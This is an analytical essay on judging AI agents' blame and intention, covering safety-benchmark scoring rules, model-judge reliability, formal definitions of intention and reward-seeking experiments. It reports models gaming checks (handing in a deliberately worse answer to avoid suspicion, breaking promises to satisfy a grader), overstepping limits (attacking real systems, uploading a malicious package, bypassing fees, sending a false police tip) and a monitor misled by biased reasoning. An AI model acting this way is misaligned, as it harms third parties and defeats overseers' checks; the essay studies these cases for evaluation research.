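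People sometimes blame the nearest human even when that person had little control. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* asked people who was responsible when surgery with a robot went wrong. Respondents chose the surgeon when the surgeon controlled the robot and the manufacturer when the robot had a technical fault. When the robot was autonomous, they disagreed widely but named the surgeon most often, even though the surgeon had little part in the decisions. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. We would expect people to name the manufacturer if they were looking for the party best able to pay or to fix the machine.

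People judging AI systems appear to consider intention when the story shows that someone chose the harm, and how careful people were when nobody chose it. When nobody chose the harm, a worse outcome can also raise blame for everyone involved. However, the evidence on intention comes from one bank-hacking story, and the evidence on outcomes comes from hospital cases.

### What invented cases leave out

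These stories all state facts that would be disputed after a real accident. Participants know that Henry didn't ask the AI to hack a bank, and that the company's tests had revealed the danger. A jury would have to work this out from logs, witnesses and lawyers' arguments, then discuss it as a group. Participants also risk nothing by blaming the wrong party, and an anonymous online survey removes most of the usual pressure to justify blame.

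The list of parties in a survey may shape the answers. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, which compared blame for authorities and their subordinates, points out that asking about both may prompt people to compare them. If a survey offered only one, people looking for someone to blame might choose it. People may also blame an AI partly because the survey lists it. Asking "Who is to blame?" with an empty text field before showing any list would reveal how many people think of the AI without prompting.

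## How safety evaluations score accidents and failed attempts by AI agents

In a typical safety evaluation, an AI agent works on a task in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system where it can't do real damage. The test software saves the agent's trajectory, the full record of its steps, tool calls and results. A scoring rule then determines the verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe". Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the verdict depends on what the agent was trying to do, what it did, or what happened as a result.

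### Four ways to delete a backup

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a company's server but to leave the backups alone. The run could end in four ways:

- **Deliberate deletion:** the agent notes that the customer backup is off limits and deletes it anyway, because it is the largest folder. No other copy exists.
- **Refused deletion:** the agent makes the same decision, but the server denies it permission.
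- **Wrong folder:** the agent means to delete temporary files, confuses two similar names and deletes the only backup.
- **Careless deletion:** the agent deletes a folder without checking what is in it. The folder was a backup, but another copy exists.

The first three are intentional, attempted and accidental harm. The fourth is carelessness that harms nobody, the case missing from Arbel's experiments on negligence.

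The simplest way to score an agent is by outcome alone. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, wrote a script for each of their 356 tasks to check the files, databases and websites for a specific kind of damage after the run. Because a script can't detect an attempt that changed nothing, they also used a model judge, a language model that scores another model's behaviour. The judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and labels unsafe behaviour that the agent completed separately from unsafe behaviour that it only attempted.

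Other evaluations score the agent's actions. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as unsafe if the agent carried out at least one action that broke the safety rules, even if it achieved nothing harmful. Actions blocked before they run don't count. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instructs the judge to assess what the agent did and claimed, not what the environment returned. A refused attempt can therefore count, and one of the paper's examples of a violation is trying to edit a shared document with read-only access. In *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), each task has its own list of harmful actions, and a single one makes the run unsafe whatever happens later, so an agent that deleted a backup and then restored it could still fail.

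Two safety evaluations include intention in their scoring rules. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) marks a run as unsafe if the agent shows a clear harmful intention but fails, or if it causes serious harm without meaning to. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts only deliberate steps towards a harmful result, not ordinary mistakes.

The table applies each rule to the backup, sometimes beyond the rule's original use. For example, Zhang and colleagues count violations only when the user's request is harmful.

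| Rule | Deliberate deletion | Refused deletion | Wrong folder | Careless deletion, copy exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, script | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | No answer until someone writes the script |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, model judge | Unsafe, complete | Unsafe, incomplete | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unsafe | Safe, if the refusal counts as a block | Unsafe | Unsafe |
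| Wang and colleagues | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | No clear answer |
| Li and colleagues | Unsafe | Depends on the task's list | Unsafe | Depends on the task's list |
| Luo and colleagues | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | No clear answer |
| Jones and colleagues | Counts | Probably counts | Left out | No clear answer |

The deliberate deletion counts against the agent under all seven rules. The refused deletion and the wrong folder are scored differently depending on the rule, and only one rule clearly settles the careless deletion. A script would mark the careless deletion unsafe if it checks whether the folder still exists, but safe if it checks whether the data survive. Wang and colleagues leave out ordinary bugs and keep failures that could have irreversible or high-stakes consequences, but the spare copy makes it unclear which kind the careless deletion is. Under Luo and colleagues' rule,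 the agent shows no clear harmful intention and does no serious harm. They flag such borderline runs as ambiguous and label them twice, by a strict standard and a lenient one.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses separate labels in its test data for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. The deliberate deletion and the wrong-folder deletion could then have the same harm label but different failure labels. However, only runs already labelled unsafe get these labels, so if a reviewer called the careless deletion safe because a copy existed, the data would not record the carelessness.

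### The choice of rule can reverse a ranking

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often four of them behaved unsafely in runs that reached the dangerous part of the task.

| Model | Unsafe according to the model judge | Unsafe according to the script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% |
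| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% |

The judge rated Claude Sonnet 4 the safest of the seven models and o3-mini the least safe. But Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 did the most damage as measured by the scripts, while o3-mini was practically tied with the other four for the least.

One explanation is that weaker agents try harmful things and fail. An outcome-only score would then make incompetent agents look safer, and the same agent would look more dangerous as it became more capable. But the gap between the two columns doesn't reflect only failed attempts, because the scripts also miss harmful text, such as an abusive message to a colleague, and the judge makes mistakes. Even for Claude Sonnet 4, whose two totals match, the two methods flagged different runs. In about 15% of tasks, the judge called the run safe but the script found damage.

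Zhang and colleagues compared violations with completed harms. They gave five models harmful requests, with and without "skills", which are reusable written instructions for ordinary tasks. When asked to microwave a mobile phone, one agent refused without skills, but with them it put the phone in the microwave and turned it on, despite recognising the danger. On average, skills raised the share of runs with an executed violation by 10.3 percentage points, but the share that achieved the harmful goal by only 6.1. In a closer comparison, 50 of 151 runs that had been safe without skills became unsafe with them. The agent never achieved the harmful goal in 24 of those 50, so a rule that counted only completed harm would have missed nearly half of the new violations.

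Their rule also has a limitation, because it doesn't count blocked actions. When they added a guard that checks each action before it runs, the violation rate fell by 23.8 to 46.2 points, depending on the benchmark. It would have fallen even if the agent were just as willing to do harm as before. The rate is the right measure of whether the whole system is safe with the guard on, but knowing what the agent would do without the guard also requires a count of blocked attempts.

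### Deliberate steps and ordinary mistakes

Jones and colleagues make the most explicit attempt to distinguish deliberate deletion from deleting the wrong folder by mistake. They study agents that operate a computer through its screen. They call harmful behaviour "unintended" when the user didn't intend it, even if the agent acted deliberately. Their software slightly rewords an ordinary task and keeps revising it in response to what the agent does, until the agent does something harmful. The request has to stay innocent and realistic throughout. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, this produced harm from up to 72.5% of the starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that used several applications. Because these figures measure how often a determined search finds a failure, they don't show how often failures happen in normal use.

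A harm counts only if it follows from deliberate steps that appear in the agent's written reasoning. An agent that knows the user wants to keep a file but clicks "Delete" instead of "Save" has made a general mistake. Jones and colleagues exclude such mistakes because they expect more capable agents to stop making them. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and that a model could learn to disguise its reasoning.

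The rule separates bad plans from slips in carrying out good ones, which isn't the same as separating malice from accident. In the paper's main example, a user asks for an account with limited access to a server, and the agent turns on password logins for everyone, which makes the server easier to attack. The agent changed the setting on purpose, but only because it had misread the request and thought the change was part of the job. It intended the action but not the harm. If it also didn't expect the harm, the harm is accidental, as it is when Grace deliberately stirs what she thinks is sugar into the coffee.

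### How accurate are model judges?

Most of these rules depend on a model judge, so the accuracy of their results depends on the accuracy of its verdicts. Li and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with three human reviewers on 300 trajectories (30 tasks, two agents, five attempts each). The tasks are innocent office requests with a hidden risk, such as scheduling a meeting about an employee's resignation without revealing it in a shared calendar. The judge agreed with the majority of reviewers 90.0% of the time and with their unanimous opinion 88.3% of the time. Pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time on average.

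The judge's lower score when the reviewers were unanimous, 88.3%, appears to be a share of all 300 runs, not just the unanimous ones. If three people give yes-or-no verdicts on 300 runs and pairs of them agree 93.3% of the time, they must be unanimous on 270 runs and split on 30. No whole number of runs out of 270 gives 88.3%, but 265 out of 300 does. The judge therefore appears to have matched the reviewers on 265 of the 270 unanimous runs and sided with the majority on only 5 of the 30 split ones. If so, it is very reliable on clear cases and poor on contested ones, which seem likely to include accidents and near misses.

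The reviewers also saw the judge's verdicts before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. Li and colleagues then used the disputed tasks to improve the judge, so the final version may be better than these figures suggest. They don't say how many of the 300 runs were unsafe. If 90% were safe, a judge that labelled every run safe would score 90%.

The benchmark's main measure is the share of tasks on which an agent stays safe in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.3%. Small judging errors add up over five attempts. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe runs at random, a perfectly safe agent would pass only about 77% of tasks (0.95⁵).

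A judge's accuracy also depends on which answers count as correct. Luo and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models as judges on the same 1,476 runs, labelling the ambiguous ones by either the strict standard or the lenient one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 83.5% of the time by the strict standard and 74.1% by the lenient one, while GPT-4.1 was right 78.2% and 90.0% of the time. Which of the two is the better judge therefore depends on how people label borderline runs. Showing GPT-4.1 a few similar past cases with explained verdicts raised its accuracy to 86.5% by the strict standard and 93.8% by the lenient one, so a judge can learn to apply a particular standard from examples. Both models are now old, but people still need to specify which standard newer judges should apply.

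Locating a fault in an agent's run is harder than noticing that the run contains one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at telling risky runs from safe ones, on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. It scored 36 when it had to locate the risky steps to within three steps and name the exact type of failure. A model that can't locate a mistake will struggle to judge whether it was deliberate, careless or unlucky.

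### What the judge gets to see

A judge can't weigh an outcome that it never sees. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave the same model different evidence about the same runs. One version read the trajectory. Another could inspect the files, accounts and settings that the agent left behind but couldn't read the trajectory. Across 127 confirmed harms, the results were:

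| Who noticed the harm | Number of harms |
|---|---|
| Both judges | 66 |
| Only the judge that inspected the final state | 33 |
| Only the judge that read the trajectory | 10 |
| Neither | 18 |

The two judges tended to miss different kinds of harm. In an illustration by Setia and colleagues, an agent sends a presentation to the group the user named, but the group includes someone outside the company. The trajectory looks like routine office work, and only the group's membership list reveals the leak. An accident can easily look like this, because an agent that doesn't know it is causing harm won't mention it. In contrast, eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge noticed had left the world unchanged. In those runs, the harm was that the agent obeyed an instruction, such as a malicious one hidden in its material.

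Counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it caught 86% of the harms, compared with 60% for the trajectory judge alone and 78% for the state judge alone. It also raised more false alarms. Of 86 harmless runs, the trajectory judge wrongly flagged 6 and the state judge 14. Giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than combining two separate verdicts, apparently because a judge that had the trajectory checked less. On one set of tasks, it looked up evidence an average of 7.4 times per run, compared with 18.5 for the judge that had only the final state.

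### Good results and bad reasoning

A judge might excuse the careless deletion because everything turned out fine. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar error, called fallacy oversight, in models that compare two answers to a question. The judge attends to the final result and ignores errors in the reasoning that led to it. To measure this, the researchers take the better of two correct answers and replace its reasoning with nonsense, leaving the conclusion unchanged. A judge that follows the reasoning should then prefer the other answer.

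Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test in October 2026. After allowing for chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the nonsense in 35 of 100 cases, and five judges from 2026 overlooked it in 2 to 10. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 10, was clearly above 5, the paper's threshold for calling something a bias.

This is a large improvement on an easy test. One rewritten answer calculates the price of a magazine by consulting the Sphinx and counting unicorn horns. A judge that detects this may still miss a check that an agent skipped at step 14 of a long trajectory. The test also uses short answers to questions with known solutions, rather than actions with consequences.

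The newer judges were much more sensitive to tone. Rewriting an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful changed 29 to 38 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance, although the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. This could matter for agents because their own explanations and reports of what they did are part of the evidence.

### Are model judges harsher on machines?

Language models that score AI agents are always judging machines, and people tend to judge machines more harshly than humans for the same accident. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models share this tendency. The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, so the results are a historical baseline rather than a description of current judges.

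One of their experiments used four car accidents from *How Humans Judge Machines*, including the falling tree. On scales from 0 to 1, GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action 0.08 more harmful and 0.08 less morally right than the human driver's identical action. But it rated the car's action 0.08 less intentional, whereas people had rated it more intentional. GPT-4's harsher judgment therefore can't have come from rating the car's action as more intentional. GPT-3.5 also rated the car's action as more harmful, but its ratings of moral rightness did not clearly differ between the car and the human driver.

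Chu and colleagues then wrote a new story to rule out memorisation. In it, a car suddenly changes lanes, and a supermarket's driver or driverless vehicle swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. The table gives the average blame on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Human driver | Driverless vehicle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 259 people in China | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 |
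| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 |

GPT-4's gap is about twice as large as the human gap in rating points, and five times as large by Cohen's d because GPT-4's answers varied so little. But the question about the driverless vehicle covered both the driving system and its manufacturer, so some of the extra blame may be for a company that could have built a safer car. The human driver has no equivalent. The results from the four earlier accidents don't have this problem, and they show a much smaller gap.

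If current judges have the same bias and apply it equally to every AI agent, the agents' ranking would stay the same, but they would look worse than human workers doing the same job. If the bias applied mainly to accidents, it would also distort the ranking, because it would penalise clumsy agents more than malicious ones. Chu and colleagues' stories are all about accidents, so they can't show whether the bias applies mainly to them.

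### A test that changes only the outcome

None of these studies keeps an agent's trajectory fixed and changes only what happens after its last action, so none can measure how much weight a model judge gives to outcomes. Setia and colleagues come closest, but they kept the agent's command and its effects identical and varied how the task was framed and what report it asked for. When the task described the work as authorised, the judge that read the trajectory detected the harm in 1 of 6 runs instead of 4. The judge that inspected the final state detected it in all 6 runs under both framings. With so few runs, the drop could easily be due to chance.

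The backup example suggests how to run the missing test:

1. Collect runs in which an agent deletes a backup. In some it knows what it is deleting, in some it doesn't check, and in some it checks properly but a wrong label misleads it.
2. Cut each record immediately after the delete command and add one of two endings. In one, a system log shows that another copy exists. In the other, it shows that the data are gone.
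3. Give each version to the judge in a separate conversation, with the same scoring rule. Ask for a verdict, and then ask how likely the loss was and how careful the agent had been.
4. Repeat some identical versions to see how often the verdict changes by chance, and have people judge the same runs.

As an invented example, suppose the judge calls 150 of 200 careless runs unsafe when the data are lost, but only 110 when a copy exists. The outcome weight is then 40 out of 200, or 20 percentage points. This difference is correct if the rule scores damage, but an error if it scores conduct.

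The judge's scores might be defensible even under the second kind of rule, because a spare copy suggests that the company copies everything, which would make the deletion less reckless than it looked. Another version of the test could remove this ambiguity by stating, in the files the agent reads before acting, that nine out of ten folders have copies. If the outcome then stopped affecting the scores, the judge had been using it to estimate the risk, as Kneer and Skoczeń's participants may have done before an expert told them the chance of a flood. If the outcome still affected the scores, the judge would be responding to luck.

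A third ending, in which the server refuses the command, would add failed attempts. Researchers could then compare these with the misled agent's accidents, using the kind of record that safety evaluations already collect. This comparison is missing from the research on language models.

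## Finding out what an AI agent intended

The previous section explained the agent's behavior in each of the four backup runs. For example, one agent knowingly deleted the customer backup, and another confused two folder names. A real trajectory shows only the command and perhaps some written reasoning before it. To call the deletion intentional, an investigator needs a definition of intention that applies to software and a way to test whether the agent's behavior meets it.

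Under one definition, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been certain to happen anyway. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. This definition doesn't require the agent to be conscious.

Suppose an agent deletes log files from a server. Deleting them takes 1 unit of effort and frees the disk space the agent needs for a task worth 10. Keeping them takes no effort, but the task fails. The logs also hold the only record of an error the agent made, so deleting them hides the error, though hiding it has no value to this agent.

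| Situation | Delete the logs | Keep the logs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | Delete |
| The space is free anyway | 9 | 10 | Keep |
| The error stays hidden anyway | 9 | 0 | Delete |

The agent chooses differently when it is guaranteed the space whatever it does, so it intended to free space. Its choice stays the same when the error is guaranteed to stay hidden, so it didn't intend to hide the error, even if it knew that its action would do so.

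The simple definition fails when an agent has two reasons that are each enough for it to act. Suppose a second agent also values hiding the error, at 5, so that deleting the logs is worth 14. Keeping them is worth 10 if the space is free anyway, and 5 if the error stays hidden anyway. The agent deletes the logs in either case, so by the simple definition it intended neither outcome. Keeping the logs is better only if both outcomes are guaranteed, by 15 to 14. A better definition finds the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would change the choice, and counts everything in that set as intended. The set contains both outcomes for the second agent, but only the free space for the first.

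### Two formal versions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this idea into mathematics. They describe an agent by its beliefs about what causes what, with probabilities attached, and by a utility function that scores every way things could turn out. Let a be the action it took and O the variable in question, such as whether the disk has space. The agent intends to affect O if some set of variables O′ that includes O satisfies

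EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ fixed at the values a would give it)

and no smaller part of O′ does. EU is expected utility, and the maximum is over the alternatives a′ in a "reference set" that the investigator chooses.

An agent can intend to affect something without intending the result. A surgeon who removes part of a lung to save a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails and the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second step, in which an agent intends a particular result only if it thought that result possible and expected no other possible result to be better.

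*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the second step. A recommendation algorithm picks videos to maximise viewing time. It can increase viewing time by showing addictive videos. Viewing time would be highest if a user fell asleep with the app running, but the algorithm can't cause that. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the viewing time from sleeping users but not the viewing time it causes by showing addictive videos.

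Ward and colleagues replace both steps with a single condition on particular outcomes in particular circumstances:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed as π would leave them in circumstances W)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and π̂ is an alternative from the reference set. Both Y and W have to be as small as possible. An agent therefore can't intend an outcome it believes it can't influence, which rules out the sleeping users.

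Both versions depend on what the agent believes, so they classify Grace's coffee correctly. She intends her friend's death if she stirs in sugar believing it is poison, but not if she stirs in poison believing it is sugar. They also correctly classify an old puzzle case in which Louis, driving to kill his uncle, is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian. The pedestrian turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted the death and caused it, but he didn't intend to cause it that way.

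### Where the definitions give odd answers

Neither definition counts a foreseen side effect as intended. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. Lawyers have a separate category, indirect intent, for almost certain side effects, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane to collect insurance. An investigator who finds that an agent didn't intend a harm still has to ask whether it expected the harm.

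A different problem arises when one valuable result leads to another. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student for whom studying lowers her utility by 1 but brings good grades, worth 10, which in turn bring a job, also worth 10. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and she would stop studying (20 against 19). If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study (19 against 10). The smallest set of results whose guarantee would make her stop therefore contains just the grades, and the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, but an investigator has to know to add it. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same problem because it also requires the smallest set.

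Conclusions about intention can also depend on how the investigator divides up events. In one version of the trolley problem, pulling a lever sends the trolley round a loop, where it hits a man, which stops it before it reaches five others. If the investigator treats the collision and the death as separate events, whoever pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death, whereas if they count as one event, that person intends the death too.

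The choice of reference set also matters. Freeing space explains why the agent deleted the logs rather than doing nothing, but not why it deleted them rather than compressing them, if compression would also have freed enough space. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model, and suggest that the reference set include the default action and sometimes the action that society considers moral.

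### Turning the definition into tests

Nobody can look up an AI agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. The investigator holds an outcome fixed and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this definition agrees with their first one if the agent always finds the best policy, however its surroundings change, and switches policies only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

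The method works well on a simple game-playing agent. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

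Language models are harder to test because the investigator usually guarantees an outcome by adding words to the prompt, and those words can have other effects. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. If we ignore any other effects of the added words, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may instead have caused the refusal, either by helping GPT-4 recognise the instructions or by making it give more weight to avoiding harm.

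An investigator of the deleted logs could reduce this risk by combining several tests:

1. Repeat the original run many times to find out how often the agent deletes the logs.
2. Change the incentive, for example by giving the server a larger disk. An agent that wanted space should now keep the logs.
3. Change what the agent believes, for example by telling it that another server already holds copies. Deleting the logs can no longer hide the error, so an agent that wanted only to hide it should stop.
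4. Add an irrelevant sentence of similar length, to see how much the behaviour changes for no good reason.

Repetition matters because a single run can mislead in either direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Someone who watched one run chosen at random would have had about a four-in-five chance of seeing nothing wrong.

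In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. One of these models, an internal research model, appeared to show restraint by stopping its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. But it continued the attack in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in the original trajectory.

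Anthropic also tested the models' beliefs by editing the evidence in front of them. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its belief that the attack was authorised therefore affected what it did, although it had hardly checked that belief.

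### Does the model want to please its grader?

The most developed test of this kind changes a model's beliefs through training instead of the prompt. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. These two behaviours look the same when the grader rewards what the developers want.

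In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated reward-seeking from other motives by making two copies of a model believe opposite things. They fine-tuned each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how AI models behave, so the model can't imitate behaviour it has read about in them.

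In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that when a model learned of one party's preference, it tended to assume that others shared it. If it began writing for-loops after reading that the grader liked them, it might have been trying to please the user. Giving the user and the grader opposing preferences solved this problem.

For a behaviour f, such as writing for-loops, the measure is

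gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with the other party. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues first convert the rates to log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much further toward that limit. They checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the correct party for all three versions.

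They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised to be honest and can finish only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each version broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
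| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often in the second condition. The late version broke it less often, and frequently wrote out its reasoning for doing so. Under the counterfactual definition, this is good evidence that it was trying to satisfy the grader when it broke the promise. The difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate alone, because both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version well below its original level, perhaps by making honesty more prominent.

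The pattern also held across 14 programming evaluations. The late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

The method can't show why a model wants the grader's approval. The model might value a high score for its own sake, or want to avoid retraining that would change its other goals, and either motive would produce the same gap. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and acknowledge that the two sets of documents may differ in ways they didn't notice. They instil the beliefs through training partly because a model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

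### The model's own account

Reading what an agent wrote before it acted is much easier than running these experiments, and it can provide strong evidence that the agent intended to do wrong. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

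A model's reasoning is much weaker evidence about an aim it doesn't mention than about one it does. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of runs, but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of runs, the model aimed its final action at the grader without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

An innocent explanation can also be misleading. In the most serious incident in Anthropic's September assessment, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted that account and reported that the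 models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

Several checks had changed the company's view:

- If the model went ahead only because it believed in the simulation, evidence against the simulation should have stopped it. Making that evidence clearer made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
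- Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise a real system.
- When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning combined with recklessness. The model may have talked itself into believing that the internet was fake, or whether it was real may have made little difference to what the model did. The reruns fit both explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that checks another model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the incident because the biased reasoning convinced it that the targets were simulated.

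None of this implies that Mythos 5 had a goal of hurting anyone. Anthropic found no goal beyond completing the exercise, which was to retrieve a hidden piece of data. A direct test would be to give the model the data at the start. If it then did not attack PyPI, the original attack was a means of completing the exercise.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious cases from testing and everyday work inside the company. "Unintended" here means that Anthropic didn't intend the actions, which leaves open what the model intended. The report, published in October, groups the cases into four kinds:

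- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a fee or an access token to reach data
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

The best-known case is a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted about an unsolved murder. The model had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)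 reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

These facts about the action are well supported, since the company's account and the police records agree that the model sent the tip. The text of the tip is plainly invented, because a language model can't have been near the scene.

Anthropic infers the motive, attributing most of the cases in the report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This is plausible for the data behind a fee, and easy to test by giving Claude a permitted route to the same data. If Claude takes that route whenever one is available, it probably bypassed the fee only to get the data. Persistence explains the false tip less well, because no restriction seems to have kept the model from completing its task. It could have performed an example task on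 any page with a harmless search box.

Reruns on an offline copy of the page could compare other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Change to the run | What the model should do if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| It sent the form to complete its example task | Count the task as complete once the form is filled in | Stop before sending |
| It wanted to mislead the police | Tell it that the form isn't connected to anything | Stop sending tips |
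| It didn't realise that anyone would act on the tip | State on the page that detectives read every tip | Stop sending tips |
| It took the lack of a rule about forms as permission | Add a rule against submitting forms | Stop sending tips |

The first explanation seems most likely, given the task and the vagueness of the tip. If it is right, the model intended to send a false statement to finish the task, but did not intend to deceive a detective. It would then resemble the first log-deleting agent, which hid an error without caring whether it was hidden. The third test would still matter, because a model that reads that detectives will see the tip and sends it anyway is knowingly wasting their time.

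### Are these really intentions?

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, cited by Ward and colleagues, warns against describing language models with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends", because the words suggest a human mind. Other researchers choose wording that avoids this problem. One group describes a manipulative system as acting "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and another defines lying by language models without mentioning intent.

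Ward and colleagues reply that a definition people can test through behaviour makes such words precise. "The agent deleted the logs to free space" then means that it would have kept them if there had already been enough space, which can be true of a system with no inner experience. The statement is also useful because it implies that a larger disk would prevent the next deletion, whereas an agent that deletes logs to hide errors would need a different remedy. Højmark and colleagues' result is similarly useful because it suggests that the late version of o3 can't be relied on to keep promises if it thinks its grader rewards breaking them.

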